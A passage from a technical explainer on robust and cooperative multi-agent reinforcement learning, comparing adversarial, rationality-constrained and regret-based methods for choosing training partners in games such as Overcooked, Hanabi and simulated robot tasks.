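2. The *k* adversaries that hurt it most learn to do more damage, and the others stay as they are.
3. The agent plays against the whole herd again to find the new worst *k*.
4. The agent learns to raise its average return against those *k*.

With *k* = 1, the agent trains only against the worst member of the herd. A larger *k* averages over the *k* worst members, which reduces the influence of an extreme adversary. Suppose four adversaries in the joint-or-solo game sabotage 100%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. With *k* = 1, the joint plan earns 0, so the agent works alone. With *k* = 3, the joint plan earns an average of (0 + 7 + 8)/3 = 5, so the agent chooses it.

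But the herd is less pessimistic only while its adversaries behave differently, and nothing in the objective keeps them different. They differ only because they learn imperfectly or at different rates. If every adversary in the worst *k* learned perfectly, each would settle on the most damaging behaviour allowed, and their average would equal the worst case. In this game, they would all sabotage 100% of the time, and the agent would go back to working alone.

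The results are still good. Like Pinto and colleagues, Dong and colleagues used simulated robots and an adversary that pushes on them, and they put returns on a normalized scale. In Hopper, the herd-trained agent scored 0.95 without disturbance, against 0.78 for an ordinary agent and 0.79 for one trained with a single adversary. Against new adversaries trained to beat each agent, the herd-trained agent scored 0.84, the ordinary agent 0.42 and the single-adversary agent 0.54. In HalfCheetah, training with the herd raised the undisturbed score from 0.77 to 0.87, while training with a single adversary lowered it to 0.72. In Walker2d, training with the herd left the undisturbed score almost unchanged, at 0.84 against 0.85, and nearly doubled the score against the worst adversary, from 0.36 to 0.68, but the scores varied a lot between runs.

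A gain in nominal performance means that ordinary training had not found the agent that performs best without interference. Being pushed around can help a robot discover better ways of moving, and this benefit can outweigh the performance lost to extra caution.

### Adversaries that start weak

An adversary that is too strong too early can leave the agent with nothing to learn from. If every episode goes badly whatever the agent does, its returns don't show which actions were better. Lee and colleagues suspected this was why some of their driving robots failed to become robust. Training the robot and the adversary together from scratch didn't work, and neither did training a new robot against an already skilled adversary. Only robots that could already do the task improved, and not all of those did.

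In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a simulated car had to keep to its lane or change lanes on an empty three-lane road while an adversary disturbed its acceleration and steering by up to 20% of their maximum. A purely hostile adversary almost always used the largest disturbance it could. Some of the drivers trained against it were too cautious, some never recovered from early failures, and others learned to handle only large disturbances. The paper dealt with this problem by changing the adversary's reward.

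The alternative was a semi-competitive adversary, which earned reward for hurting the driver and a bonus for keeping its disturbances small. Early in training, the driver fails easily, so the adversary can use small disturbances and collect the bonus. As the driver improves, small disturbances stop working and the adversary has to push harder. Its strength therefore follows the driver's ability without a preset schedule, although the researchers had to try several bonus sizes.

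They trained drivers against both kinds of adversary, using both the alternating method of Pinto and colleagues and fictitious self-play, in which each side learns a best response to the other's average past behaviour instead of its latest behaviour. They then tested each driver in 500 runs per condition. The driver trained against the semi-competitive adversary with fictitious self-play had no collisions under either extreme random disturbances or a newly trained adversary. When the car's steering responded more slowly than in training, this driver was safer than an ordinarily trained one and earned only slightly less reward.

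Most of the other adversarially trained drivers were both less safe and less efficient than the ordinary one. They lost efficiency without becoming safer, so that loss can't have been necessary for safety. The experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effects of the bonus and averaging, since the bonus worked well only when combined with averaging. The tests also used a model of a real car's behaviour, not the car itself.

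Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, make the adversary start out incompetent. It begins by acting at random and slowly becomes better at choosing harmful actions. It follows the same rule as the adversary under the soft limit of Nakanishi and colleagues, picking an action with probability proportional to

exp(−J/τ),

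where J is the agent's expected return after that action. The temperature τ takes the place of the price β, and the prior treats all actions as equally likely. A high temperature therefore makes the adversary act almost at random. At zero it is what Reddi and colleagues call fully rational, meaning only that it always picks the most harmful action. The training lowers the temperature as the agent makes progress. Across several simulated movement and navigation tasks, Reddi and colleagues report better performance and robustness than with the method of Pinto and colleagues.

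This curriculum can help with losses caused by poor training, but not with inherent ones. In the joint-or-solo game, an adversary that can choose freely between helping and sabotaging will sabotage about half the time at a high temperature, so the joint plan is worth about 5 and the agent prefers it. Below a temperature of about 25, sabotage becomes too common for the agent to choose the joint plan every time. But the agent can't abandon the plan entirely, because the adversary gains nothing by sabotaging an agent that works alone and would go back to acting at random, which would make the joint plan preferable again. At equilibrium, the agent chooses the joint plan about 41% of the time at a temperature of 10 and 4% at a temperature of 1. At zero it always works alone, as it would have without the curriculum.

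So a designer who expects mostly helpful partners might do better to stop before the adversary reaches full strength. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which continued the training of capable agents under several kinds of attack, gives some support for intermediate strength. Agents trained against attacks of one constant strength became robust at that strength, but much less so at clearly weaker or stronger ones. Training against random strengths gave broader protection. The best agent was trained with a method that adapts the attacks to preserve some of the agent's reward, at an intermediate setting. It did better than the agents trained on random strengths, both with and without an attack.

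### Setting a minimum for the worst case

As in the two-move game, worst-case training gives up any amount of nominal performance for the smallest improvement in the guarantee. In the joint-or-solo game with α = 0.7, the joint plan scores 10 with a willing partner and averages 3 in the worst case, while the solo plan scores 4 in both cases. The agent therefore chooses the solo plan, giving up 6 points with a willing partner to gain 1 in the worst case.

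*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) instead maximizes the nominal return on the condition that the worst-case return stays above a chosen minimum. With a minimum of 3, the agent can choose the joint plan and keep the full 10. With a minimum of 3.5, it can toss a coin to choose between the plans, which returns an average of 7 with a willing partner. Only a minimum of 4 forces it to work alone every time.

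Many existing methods instead maximize a weighted sum, roughly

nominal return + λ × worst-case return,

with a fixed weight λ that the designer finds by trial and error. In this game, the joint plan scores 10 + 3λ and the solo plan 4 + 4λ, so the agent switches abruptly from one to the other at λ = 6. Andam and colleagues show that a fixed weight is a special case of their approach. They let λ change during training, so that it rises while the agent violates the condition and falls once the agent satisfies it. The exact worst-case return is hard to compute, so they use estimated limits on how far the return could fall.

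They tested the idea with an adversary that alters observations, and ran 2,328 attackers against each method in each task. In one comparison, an agent trained with a fixed weight and one trained with a changing weight got these returns:

| Task | Fixed weight: no attack / worst attack | Changing weight: no attack / worst attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 4,903 / 3,796 | 4,983 / 4,802 |
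| Walker2d | 6,129 / 401 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| Hopper | 3,555 / 1,129 | 2,276 / 1,074 |

The changing weight gave higher nominal and worst-case returns in HalfCheetah and lower ones in Hopper. The two measures moved in opposite directions only in Walker2d, where the agent's nominal return was 6% lower and its worst-case return was more than nine times as high.

A stricter condition didn't reliably produce a more robust agent either. For the changing-weight methods in this test, the condition was a cap on the share of its return that an agent could lose under attack. With one method in HalfCheetah, a 20% cap led to a return of 4,680 under one type of attack, but a 10% cap led to 888. The HalfCheetah agent in the table lost less than 4% under the worst attack and still scored 4,802, so a good policy within the 10% cap existed, but training failed to find it.

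Setting a minimum return makes the designer's preference explicit, but it doesn't help against the adversary that stands still in *Forced Coordination*. Every agent's return is zero there, so a minimum of zero excludes no agent and any higher minimum excludes all of them.

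## Self-sabotage and the requirement that the adversary be rational

Even when a budget limits how much an adversary interferes, or a curriculum limits how skilfully, it may still prefer blocking the plate dispenser to walking anticlockwise. Lauffer and colleagues distinguish these behaviours by their effect on the adversary's own score. An adversary that walks anticlockwise would do well with a partner who did the same, but one that blocks the dispenser does badly with every partner, because each soup it prevents would have earned it 20 points too.

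They call the blocker's behaviour self-sabotage, meaning that it acts against its own reward in the underlying game to pursue a different objective it was given in training.

### A move that hurts both players

Lauffer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a one-move game. The agent chooses A or B while the adversary chooses C, D or E, and both receive the same payoff. These payoffs fit their account of the game:

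| | Adversary plays C | Adversary plays D | Adversary plays E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent plays A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Agent plays B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversary trained to minimize the agent's return always picks E, which makes both players lose 1 whatever the agent does. Since A and B then earn the same, the agent has nothing to learn. Yet it may still have a weakness. For example, an agent that always plays A gets nothing from a partner who plays D, and it could fix this by playing B more often. The adversary never exposes this weakness because E does more damage than D.

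### Partners that recognize a stranger

Self-sabotage also spoils a popular way of producing training partners. An agent that has practised with many partners should cope better with a new one, provided that the partners really differ. Adversarial diversity tries to ensure this by training a set of policies that each score high with their own copies and low with one another. For each policy π, the objective is roughly

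V(π, π) − λ × (average return of π with the other policies),

where λ sets the importance of being different. The reasoning is that two cooks who can't work together must have different habits.

But two cooks with the same habits can also score low together if each first checks whether its partner is a copy of itself and sabotages the game when it isn't. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) calls this check a handshake. In the paper's example, a cook puts a plate down in an odd place. A copy of that cook would pick the plate up, while any other cook would keep fetching onions. If the plate stays there, the first cook sabotages the game. The handshake takes only a few timesteps in self-play and brings the cross-play score close to zero, so the training objective rewards it.

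*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) measured the extent of self-sabotage in a cooperative card game. Hanabi players give each other hints and build five coloured stacks of cards in order from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. They lose a life when they play a card that doesn't fit, and losing the third life ends the game with a score of zero. The researchers trained new policies against each of four existing Hanabi programs. In three quarters of its training games, a new policy played with a copy of itself and tried to score high. In the rest, it played with the existing program and lost a point of reward for every point the pair scored.

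The new policies averaged almost 24 points with their copies and close to zero with the program they had trained against. To check whether the policies were losing on purpose or just playing in a very different style, Cui and colleagues counted how often a policy played a card that the hints had already shown to be unplayable. The average was between 1.1 and 2.4 times per game, depending on the program. A competent Hanabi program playing with its copy does this about once in 17 games. The policies also did it about 1.6 times per game with programs they had not trained against, so they had learned to lose on purpose with unfamiliar partners in general.

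Such policies make poor practice partners, as Rahman, Cui and Stone explain in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*. An agent can score well with one only if, while exploring, it happens to perform the same sequence of actions as the policy's intended partner. Until then, sensible play scores no better than bad play.

### Hiding the partner's identity

If sabotage depends on recognizing a stranger, one remedy is to make strangers unrecognizable. Cui and colleagues do this with a method called ADVERSITY, which exploits the hidden cards in Hanabi. The same series of hints and plays could have come from many different deals, so the training program can reinterpret the past. At each turn, it does the following:

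1. It decides at random whether the new policy's partner for this turn is a copy or the existing program.
2. It draws a new set of hidden cards that fits what the policy has observed. If the partner is the existing program, the draw assumes that this program made all the earlier moves.
3. It works out what would happen with these imagined cards after the policy's move and the partner's reply.
4. It counts any points in the policy's favour if the partner is a copy and against it if the partner is the existing program.
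5. It returns to the real game, which continues undisturbed.

The same history can therefore lead to a reward or a penalty, so the policy gains nothing by treating it as a handshake. It has to find moves that its copy interprets correctly and the existing program misinterprets. For example, policies trained against a program that favours number hints learned to mark playable cards with colour hints.

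With ADVERSITY, the number of cards that policies played despite knowing they were unplayable fell to 0.1 per game or less. The policies also did better with partners they had not trained against. One policy trained against the number-hinting program scored about 2 points with it, but about 20 with two of the other three programs. Its counterpart from the simpler method scored about 1 point or less with all four. A policy that fails with some partners but works well with others is much more likely to have its own style of play than one that fails with all of them.

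ADVERSITY needs hidden information, and in standard Overcooked both cooks see everything. Sarkar and colleagues therefore developed a different remedy, called mixed-play, as part of a method named CoMeDi. They train policies one at a time. Each new policy π maximizes

V(π, π) − α V(π, π*) + β × (mixed-play return),

where π* is whichever earlier policy works best with π. The weights α and β set the importance of clashing with π* and of doing well in mixed-play.

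A mixed-play episode has two phases. Until a randomly chosen timestep, each cook's moves come at random from π or π*, and the training program discards this phase. From then on, both cooks follow π and earn reward for scoring. A cook that sees an untouched plate can no longer be sure that its partner is a stranger, because the episode may be about to turn into ordinary self-play. If it sabotages the game, it may lose points it would have been rewarded for.

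They tested the effect of β in a game called Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line with five positions and move at the same time, twice per game. They score when they land on the same spot, for a maximum of 2 points. A player who steps off the line ends the game with a penalty, so stepping off is an easy way to sabotage an unfamiliar partner.

| Weight of mixed-play (β) | Self-play score | Cross-play games in which a player steps off | Cross-play games with a perfect score |
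| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.62 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0% | 24% |

Without mixed-play, the new policy sabotaged some games and also played worse with a copy of itself, apparently because handshaking used up good moves. With too much mixed-play, it often behaved just like the earlier policy, so it added little variety.

Mixed-play works only if players lose something by repeating a handshake. If signalling carries no penalty, they can repeat the handshake at every timestep and notice when the episode turns into self-play, as Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge. Even when players can't do this, mixed-play may not fully prevent self-sabotage. In *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025) compared CoMeDi, which uses mixed-play, with their own method in a task where two players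 had to meet at one of four landmarks. Either player could end the episode by leaving the area. In sets of eight policies, the average rate of such exits in cross-play was 59% for LIPO, a plain form of adversarial diversity, 9% for CoMeDi and 1% for the new method. Most of CoMeDi's exits came from the last of its eight policies, which left in 57% of episodes.

The new method applies the same principle as mixed-play, but more thoroughly. It uses a model of the task to simulate self-play from states throughout the cross-play episodes, whereas CoMeDi starts self-play from one random point per episode.

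Lauffer and colleagues give an example of sabotage that no such remedy can prevent, because it does not depend on recognizing anyone:

| | Second player: C | Second player: D | Second player: E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First player: A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| First player: B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose a designer wants two different policies, each of which can play in either seat. The natural pair is a policy that plays A or C, depending on its seat, and another that plays B or E. Each policy scores 1 with a copy of itself, and the two score 0 with each other whichever seats they take.

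But adversarial diversity rewards replacing C with D. The first policy then scores only 0.9 with its copy, but one of the cross-play scores falls to −1. With λ = 0.25, the value used in the experiments, the objective summed over the two policies rises from 2 to 2.15. D is worse than C whatever the first player does, so choosing it is sabotage. Because the game has a single move, there is no history to disguise. ADVERSITY and CoMeDi both leave the incentive in place.

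### A best response to somebody

Lauffer and colleagues propose to rule out such behaviour directly. In rationality-preserving policy optimization, an adversary may pursue any objective, but its policy has to be a best response to at least one possible partner. In symbols, the adversary chooses its policy π to do as much damage as it can,

subject to: there is some partner policy π′ such that π is a best response to π′.

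They call an adversary that meets this condition rational. Reddi and colleagues use the word in almost the opposite sense, where a fully rational adversary always picks the most harmful action.

Requiring the adversary to be rational solves the first game. E always gives the adversary −1, and the adversary's other actions never give it less than 0, so E is never a best response. C is a best response to A, and D is a best response to B, so the adversary may use either. An agent that plays A with probability *p* earns an average of *p* against C and 1 − *p* against D. The smaller of these is largest at *p* = 0.5, so the agent plays A and B with equal probability and guarantees itself an average of 0.5 against any rational partner.

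This guarantee lowers the agent's reward with some partners. With a partner who always plays C, the even mix earns 0.5, while always playing A would earn 1. Rational adversaries can still make an agent cautious, but the caution is now about partners with whom it could have succeeded.

In the second game, the condition rules out D and restores the natural pair of policies. In zero-sum games, it doesn't change the worst case. The adversary earns its reward by harming the agent, so the most damaging adversary is already a best response to the agent.

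### How Rational Policy Gradient works

Nobody can check an adversary against every possible partner, so Lauffer and colleagues developed Rational Policy Gradient, a training algorithm that aims to meet the condition indirectly. It adds a practice partner called a manipulator. The adversary, which they call a base agent, plays with the manipulator in a separate copy of the game and learns to score as high as possible there. The manipulator's reward depends instead on how much damage the adversary does when it later plays with the agent.

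A manipulator can make the adversary do harm only indirectly, by behaving so that the habits that suit the manipulator clash with the agent's. In the first game, suppose the agent usually plays A. The manipulator plays B in practice, so the adversary learns to respond with D, which gives the agent nothing. The manipulator can't teach the adversary to play E, because playing E never benefits the adversary.

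To find out which practice behaviour will do the most damage later, the manipulator looks ahead through the adversary's learning. One update works as follows:

1. The algorithm makes a temporary copy of the adversary.
2. The copy plays with the manipulator and adjusts its policy to score higher. This may happen several times.
3. The updated copy plays with the agent, which shows how much damage the new habits do.
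4. The algorithm works out how a small change in the manipulator's behaviour would have changed the copy's learning, and through it the damage. It then adjusts the manipulator to increase the damage.
5. The real adversary plays with the manipulator and takes one ordinary learning step.

If θ stands for the adversary's parameters and φ for the manipulator's, steps 2 and 4 are

θ′ = θ + a × (gradient of V(θ, φ) with respect to θ)

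φ ← φ + b × (gradient of damage(θ′) with respect to φ),

where *a* and *b* are step sizes. The second gradient exists because θ′ depends on φ through the first equation. Researchers call this technique opponent shaping. When training ends, the designer discards the manipulators.

In the first game, the agent and adversary can cycle through strategies if there are too few look-ahead steps. The agent switches to B when the adversary plays D, the adversary then switches to C, and so on. With enough look-ahead, the manipulator takes the agent's reply into account, and the agent settles on the even mix.

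An adversary that has only played with its manipulator may behave erratically with anyone else, and a manipulator could exploit this by making the practice games as odd as possible. So the adversary also spends a small part of its training trying to score well with the partners it will face in the evaluation. Lauffer and colleagues call this partner-play and gave it a weight of 0.1 in Overcooked. If the weight is too large, the manipulator loses its influence.

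The algorithm is fairly compute-intensive. The diversity version took about three times as long as ordinary adversarial diversity, and all versions need large batches of games because the look-ahead gradient is noisy. There is also no proof that the resulting adversaries are rational.

### Results in kitchens and coin games

Lauffer and colleagues applied the algorithm to several objectives, including adversarial diversity. In *Cramped Room*, the three diversity methods gave these results:

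| Method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial diversity with Rational Policy Gradient | 240 | 240 |

The low cross-play scores in the first two rows come from the cooks who blocked the plate dispenser. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that *Cramped Room* allows very little real variation in style.

That may go too far. The anticlockwise walker was a rational adversary that had learned its habits from a manipulator, and it cut a self-play agent's score from 240 points to 4.6 in the same kitchen. So cooks in *Cramped Room* can have incompatible habits, at least if one of them is inflexible. The cross-play score of 240 may mean that the cooks from the diversity method had learned to adapt to each other.

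A large gap between self-play and cross-play is therefore hard to interpret on its own. Loo and colleagues report that their method's policies served an average of 10.2 soups in *Cramped Room* when paired with copies of themselves and 0.4 when paired with each other, and they take such gaps as evidence of diversity. But they measured sabotage only in the landmark task, so some of the *Cramped Room* policies may have been blocking each other.

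The difference is easier to see in STORM, a game in which two players walk around a grid collecting green and red coins. When they meet and interact, the game draws a coin from each player's collection and pays both players 1 point if the colours match. The rational diversity method produced one policy that collected green coins and another that collected red. When these two played together, they began with different colours, but once the mismatch became clear they picked up matching coins and earned a partial reward. CoMeDi's policies earned nothing when they played together.

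Lauffer and colleagues then changed the grid so that both players lost 0.1 points for every timestep that either stood in one particular corner. CoMeDi's policies learned to use the corner in cross-play and lost many points. The rational policies avoided it with every partner.

The rational diversity method also helped agents work with partners they had not trained with. In *Forced Coordination*, self-play agents trained with different amounts of randomness could not work together at all. Agents trained with the rational diversity method scored almost perfectly with any partner when their job was to pick up the onions the other cook passed to them. In *Coordination Ring* and *Counter Circuit*, they scored much higher than self-play agents when agents from different training runs were paired.

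The most demanding test used a version of STORM in which the players couldn't see each other, and tested agents from seven training methods against three kinds of attack. An unrestricted attack minimizes the agent's return. A rational score attack does the same under the rationality condition. A rational regret attack looks for a partner with whom a second policy, trained for that purpose, does much better than the agent.

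| Training method | Return at end of training | Unrestricted attack | Rational score attack | Rational regret attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Diversity, rational | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Adversary, rational | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Regret, rational | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Regret, unrestricted | 0.13 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Adversary, unrestricted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
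| Diversity, unrestricted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent learned nothing from training against an unrestricted adversary, but training against a rational one protected it reasonably well from both rational attacks. The diversity method, which did very well in the kitchens, kept only 0.25 against the regret attack, not much more than self-play.

The results also show that the score attack can miss the most damaging rational partners. The score attack and the regret attack both have to satisfy the rationality condition, but only the score attack directly seeks the lowest return, so a perfect search would leave the agent with no more than the regret attack does. Instead, the score attack left the self-play agent with a return of 0.96, while the regret attack found a rational partner that cut it to 0.16. A designer who had run only the score attack would have judged the self-play agent to be safe.

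### Whom the condition admits and excludes

The rationality condition allows some strange partners. An adversary must be a best response to some partner's policy, but that policy can be one no person would follow. For example, a cook who spends the whole game in a corner qualifies if some possible partner cooks well alone and stops working whenever anyone else moves.

A saboteur that uses a handshake can still meet the rationality requirement. For example, a cook might test its partner with a plate, then cook as well as possible if the partner passes and sabotage the game if it fails. A copy of this cook always passes, so neither sabotages the game. The copy can't gain by skipping the test, because that would provoke sabotage. Each cook is therefore a best response to the other, as the requirement specifies.

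In practice, partner-play makes this less likely. An adversary that also earns reward for scoring with its evaluation partners loses some of that reward if it sabotages them, much as a cook does in CoMeDi's mixed-play. Lauffer and colleagues used partner-play in all their kitchen, coin and Hanabi experiments. Partner-play may therefore explain much of the experiments' success, and the rationality condition less of it.

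Tied payoffs can also make sabotage satisfy the rationality requirement. In the joint-or-solo game, the solo plan earns 4 whatever the partner does, so sabotage is as good a response to a solo player as helping. An unrestricted saboteur therefore meets the requirement, and the agent learns the solo plan under worst-case training. If sabotage reduced the solo plan's return even slightly, to 3.9, helping would always be the better response. The requirement would then exclude sabotage, and the agent would learn the joint plan, which earns 10 with a helpful partner.

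However, the rationality requirement can exclude real people, since it is meant to forbid behavior such as blocking the plates out of spite. In the coin game, no training could help against a spiteful partner, because a player needs the other's cooperation to score. But in the modified joint-or-solo game, the agent could protect itself by working alone. An agent trained only with rational partners would have no reason to learn when to do that, and would earn nothing when paired with a saboteur.

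People who make honest mistakes are usually outside the set as well. A best response never gives any probability to an inferior action, so a cook who presses the wrong key one time in ten is not a best response to anyone, unless the mistakes happen to be harmless. Another of the games from Lauffer and colleagues can be used to show why this matters:

| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
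| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent plays A | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent plays B | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

A rational partner always plays E, so the agent earns 1 with either A or B and has no reason to prefer one. Suppose a person plays E 80% of the time but slips into C 15% of the time and D 5%. With this person, A earns 0.935 on average and B earns 0.845. Rational adversaries never slip, so practice against them can't teach the agent to choose A.

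Rahman and colleagues offer another way to judge a training partner, based on what the agent has to learn. They define a minimum coverage set as a set of policies that includes a best response to every possible partner and would no longer do so if any policy were removed. An agent that can imitate every policy in the set, and can tell which one is the best response to its current partner, can play a best response to any partner. A partner is therefore worth training with if it requires a response that the other training partners don't.

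By this standard, the player who always picks E in the first game is useless, since A and B are equally good responses. The person who slips into C is useful because A is the better response, even though the slips are irrational. There are too many possible partners to find the whole set, so Rahman and colleagues' algorithm looks for a fixed number of partners that each call for a different response. They did not try to prevent self-sabotage, so their standard complements the rationality condition rather than replacing it.

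### Evidence from games with people

Lauffer and colleagues ran no controlled trial with people. Visitors to their project website can play with the trained agents, but the published results all come from software playing with software. Those results don't show whether an agent trained with rational adversaries would be a better partner for a person.

The nearest evidence concerns CoMeDi. Sarkar and colleagues produced two sets of eight kitchen policies, one with mixed-play and one without. They trained an agent on each set, partly by imitating how each policy played with a copy of itself, and had 25 people play short games with both agents. In *Coordination Ring*, the agent trained on the mixed-play set scored 3.68 on average and the other scored 2.48. In *Cramped Room*, the averages were 4.72 and 4.28.

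Removing sabotage from the training set might explain these differences, but the agent from the mixed-play set was also better at the game. When each agent played *Coordination Ring* with a copy of itself, the mixed-play agent served 5.36 soups per game and the other served 3.06. People may have scored higher with the mixed-play agent for that reason alone.

Loo and colleagues trained one agent with partners from LIPO, one with partners from CoMeDi and one with partners from their own method. They then had 40 people play 20 games each, with randomly chosen agents and kitchens. All three agents achieved similar scores, even though the three methods had produced very different amounts of sabotage in the landmark task.

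This could mean that an agent can learn to work with people despite some sabotage in training. It could also mean that the three sets of kitchen partners contained similar amounts of sabotage, since Lauffer and colleagues found that both CoMeDi and plain adversarial diversity produced cooks who blocked the plates.

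## Choosing training partners by regret

The rationality condition limits which partners an adversary may become. Another approach changes the adversary's reward, so that wrecking the task no longer earns anything. The new reward is regret, the gap between a benchmark return with a partner and the return the agent gets with that partner. The usual benchmark is the return of a best response:

regret = V(best response, partner) − V(agent, partner).

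When a partner stands still in *Forced Coordination*, even the best response scores zero, so the regret is zero and an adversary rewarded for regret gains nothing by standing still. A cook who never leaves the plate dispenser also causes little regret, for much the same reason. The anticlockwise walker lowers the score by about as much as that cook but causes far more regret. It cut a self-play agent's score to 4.6 points, and if a suitable partner could have earned about 240 with it, the agent's regret was about 235.

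### Mazes that somebody can solve

Researchers first used this reward to train adversaries that design environments. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, had an adversary build mazes by placing the agent, the goal and then the walls, one at a time. An adversary that only wants the agent to fail can wall off the goal. Their method, PAIRED, adds a second learner, the antagonist, which attempts the same maze:

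1. The adversary builds a maze.
2. The agent and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The training program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the agent's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise this number, and the agent learns to lower it.

If the goal is walled off, both learners score zero, so the adversary has to build mazes that the antagonist can solve and the agent can't. If quick solutions earn more, the antagonist scores highest on easy mazes, so the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the agent can't solve. Once the agent learns to solve that maze, the adversary needs a harder one.

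PAIRED approximates minimax regret, the statistician Leonard Savage's decision rule of choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Worst-case training follows an older rule of Abraham Wald's. Dennis and colleagues proved that the agent follows Savage's rule if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist, acting as a team, can't increase the regret, but they did not prove that training reaches such an equilibrium.

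They also proved that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided such a policy exists. The proof assumes that every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, and that the gap between the two groups is wider than the differences within either. Worst-case training doesn't guarantee this, because one impossible maze can make every policy look equally bad.

On two difficult mazes designed by people, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% and 18% of attempts. Agents trained against a purely hostile adversary succeeded in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on randomly placed walls never succeeded. Dennis and colleagues also ran a hopping-robot test in which the adversary's strength rose over the first 300 rounds of training. At full strength, the hostile adversary permanently reduced the robot's total reward to zero, while the PAIRED adversary kept the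 task possible without a carefully chosen limit on its force.

### Trusting a partner six times in ten

In the joint-or-solo game, the best response earns 10 with a helper, by choosing the joint plan, and 4 with a saboteur, by working alone. If the agent plays the joint plan with probability *p*, its regret is 6(1 − *p*) with the helper and 4*p* with the saboteur. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at *p* = 0.6:

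| Probability of joint plan | Return with helper | Return with saboteur | Regret with helper | Regret with saboteur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (worst-case training) | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.6 (minimax regret) | 7.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

An agent trained for the worst case never plays the joint plan, because its training objective includes the 4 points it might lose to a saboteur but not the 6 it might gain from a helper. Minimax regret includes both the possible loss and the possible gain.

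In the solution, the adversary helps 40% of the time and sabotages 60%, which makes the two plans equally good on average. It can't sabotage every game, because the agent would learn to work alone and its regret would fall to zero. Choosing partners by regret therefore keeps helpful ones in the training mix without a budget that requires them.

With minimax regret, the size of a missed opportunity also matters. In the two-move game with shared payoffs, an agent trained for the worst case goes right whether the best result on the left is 8 or 80. An agent trained with minimax regret goes left one time in three when that result is 8, and about 97% of the time when it is 80.

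Over ten rounds with the same partner, minimax regret also favours finding out whether the partner is a helper or a saboteur. An agent that tries the joint plan once, and works alone if it fails, has a regret of 0 with a helper and 4 with a saboteur. An agent that always works alone has a regret of 60 with a helper.

### The partner's own copy as a benchmark

A best response takes extra training to find. A cheaper benchmark is the partner's self-play score, which changes the formula to

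regret = V(partner, partner) − V(agent, partner).

Chaudhary and colleagues use this version of regret in their method for training with human-like partners. It is never larger than regret against the best response, because the best response scores at least as well with the partner as a copy of the partner would.

The choice of benchmark can reverse what the agent learns. Two helpers earn 10 together, so the agent's regret with a helper is still 6(1 − *p*). If two saboteurs earn 0 together, the agent's regret with a saboteur is −4(1 − *p*), which is never above zero. The adversary then has no reason to present saboteurs, and the agent minimizes its largest regret by playing the joint plan every time. It learns to trust every partner, earning 10 with a helper and 0 with a saboteur.

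This result is good only if every real partner means well. The self-play benchmark can also leave out well-meaning partners, such as a cook who only puts onions into pots. Two such cooks never serve a soup, so their self-play score is zero and the agent can't have positive regret with either. Yet an agent that fetched the plates and delivered the soups could do well with this cook. In one set of tests in *Cramped Room*, the estimated best-response return with a cook of this sort was about 147 points.

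### Regret in the middle of a game

Those tests come from Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, who use the best-response benchmark to create new partners throughout training. ROTATE alternates between generating a new partner (steps 1 to 3) and training the agent (step 4):

1. With the agent's policy fixed, the program trains a new partner from scratch, together with a companion that learns to be its best response.
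2. The partner learns to do well with the companion and to cause the agent regret.
3. The program adds the finished partner to a collection.
4. The agent practises with partners drawn at random from the whole collection, so that it doesn't forget how to play with earlier ones. Then the cycle starts again.

The experiments ran 20 or 30 cycles, depending on the task. The agent's policy uses the history of the game, which lets it work out what sort of partner it has. The partner's policy uses only the current state.

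Regret over whole episodes is the companion's score minus the agent's score from the usual starting position. Training the partner to maximize it brings back self-sabotage by handshake. For example, a partner that blocks the plate dispenser unless its companion picks up a plate left on the counter could score 240 with the companion and 0 with the agent, for a regret of 240.

ROTATE therefore measures regret at the states that the partner and the agent actually reach together. The partner's objective is the sum of three averages:

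- the regret at states reached in games between the partner and the agent;
- the companion's return with the partner after it takes over from the agent in the middle of such a game;
- the companion's return with the partner in ordinary games.

If the companion takes over while the plate is still on the counter, the partner is already blocking the dispenser, so the blockade now lowers the partner's score with its own companion. If the companion can't score from there, the agent has no regret in that state either. The partner does better by cooking in a style that the companion can join midway and the agent can't yet follow. This resembles the mixed-play of Sarkar and colleagues, except that the companion takes over in states from real games with the agent rather than from randomly mixed play.

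The repair may be incomplete. If the companion can pick up the plate after taking over, the partner can still sabotage the agent and lose only a few timesteps when it goes back to work. Wang and colleagues do not prove that their objective prevents sabotage.

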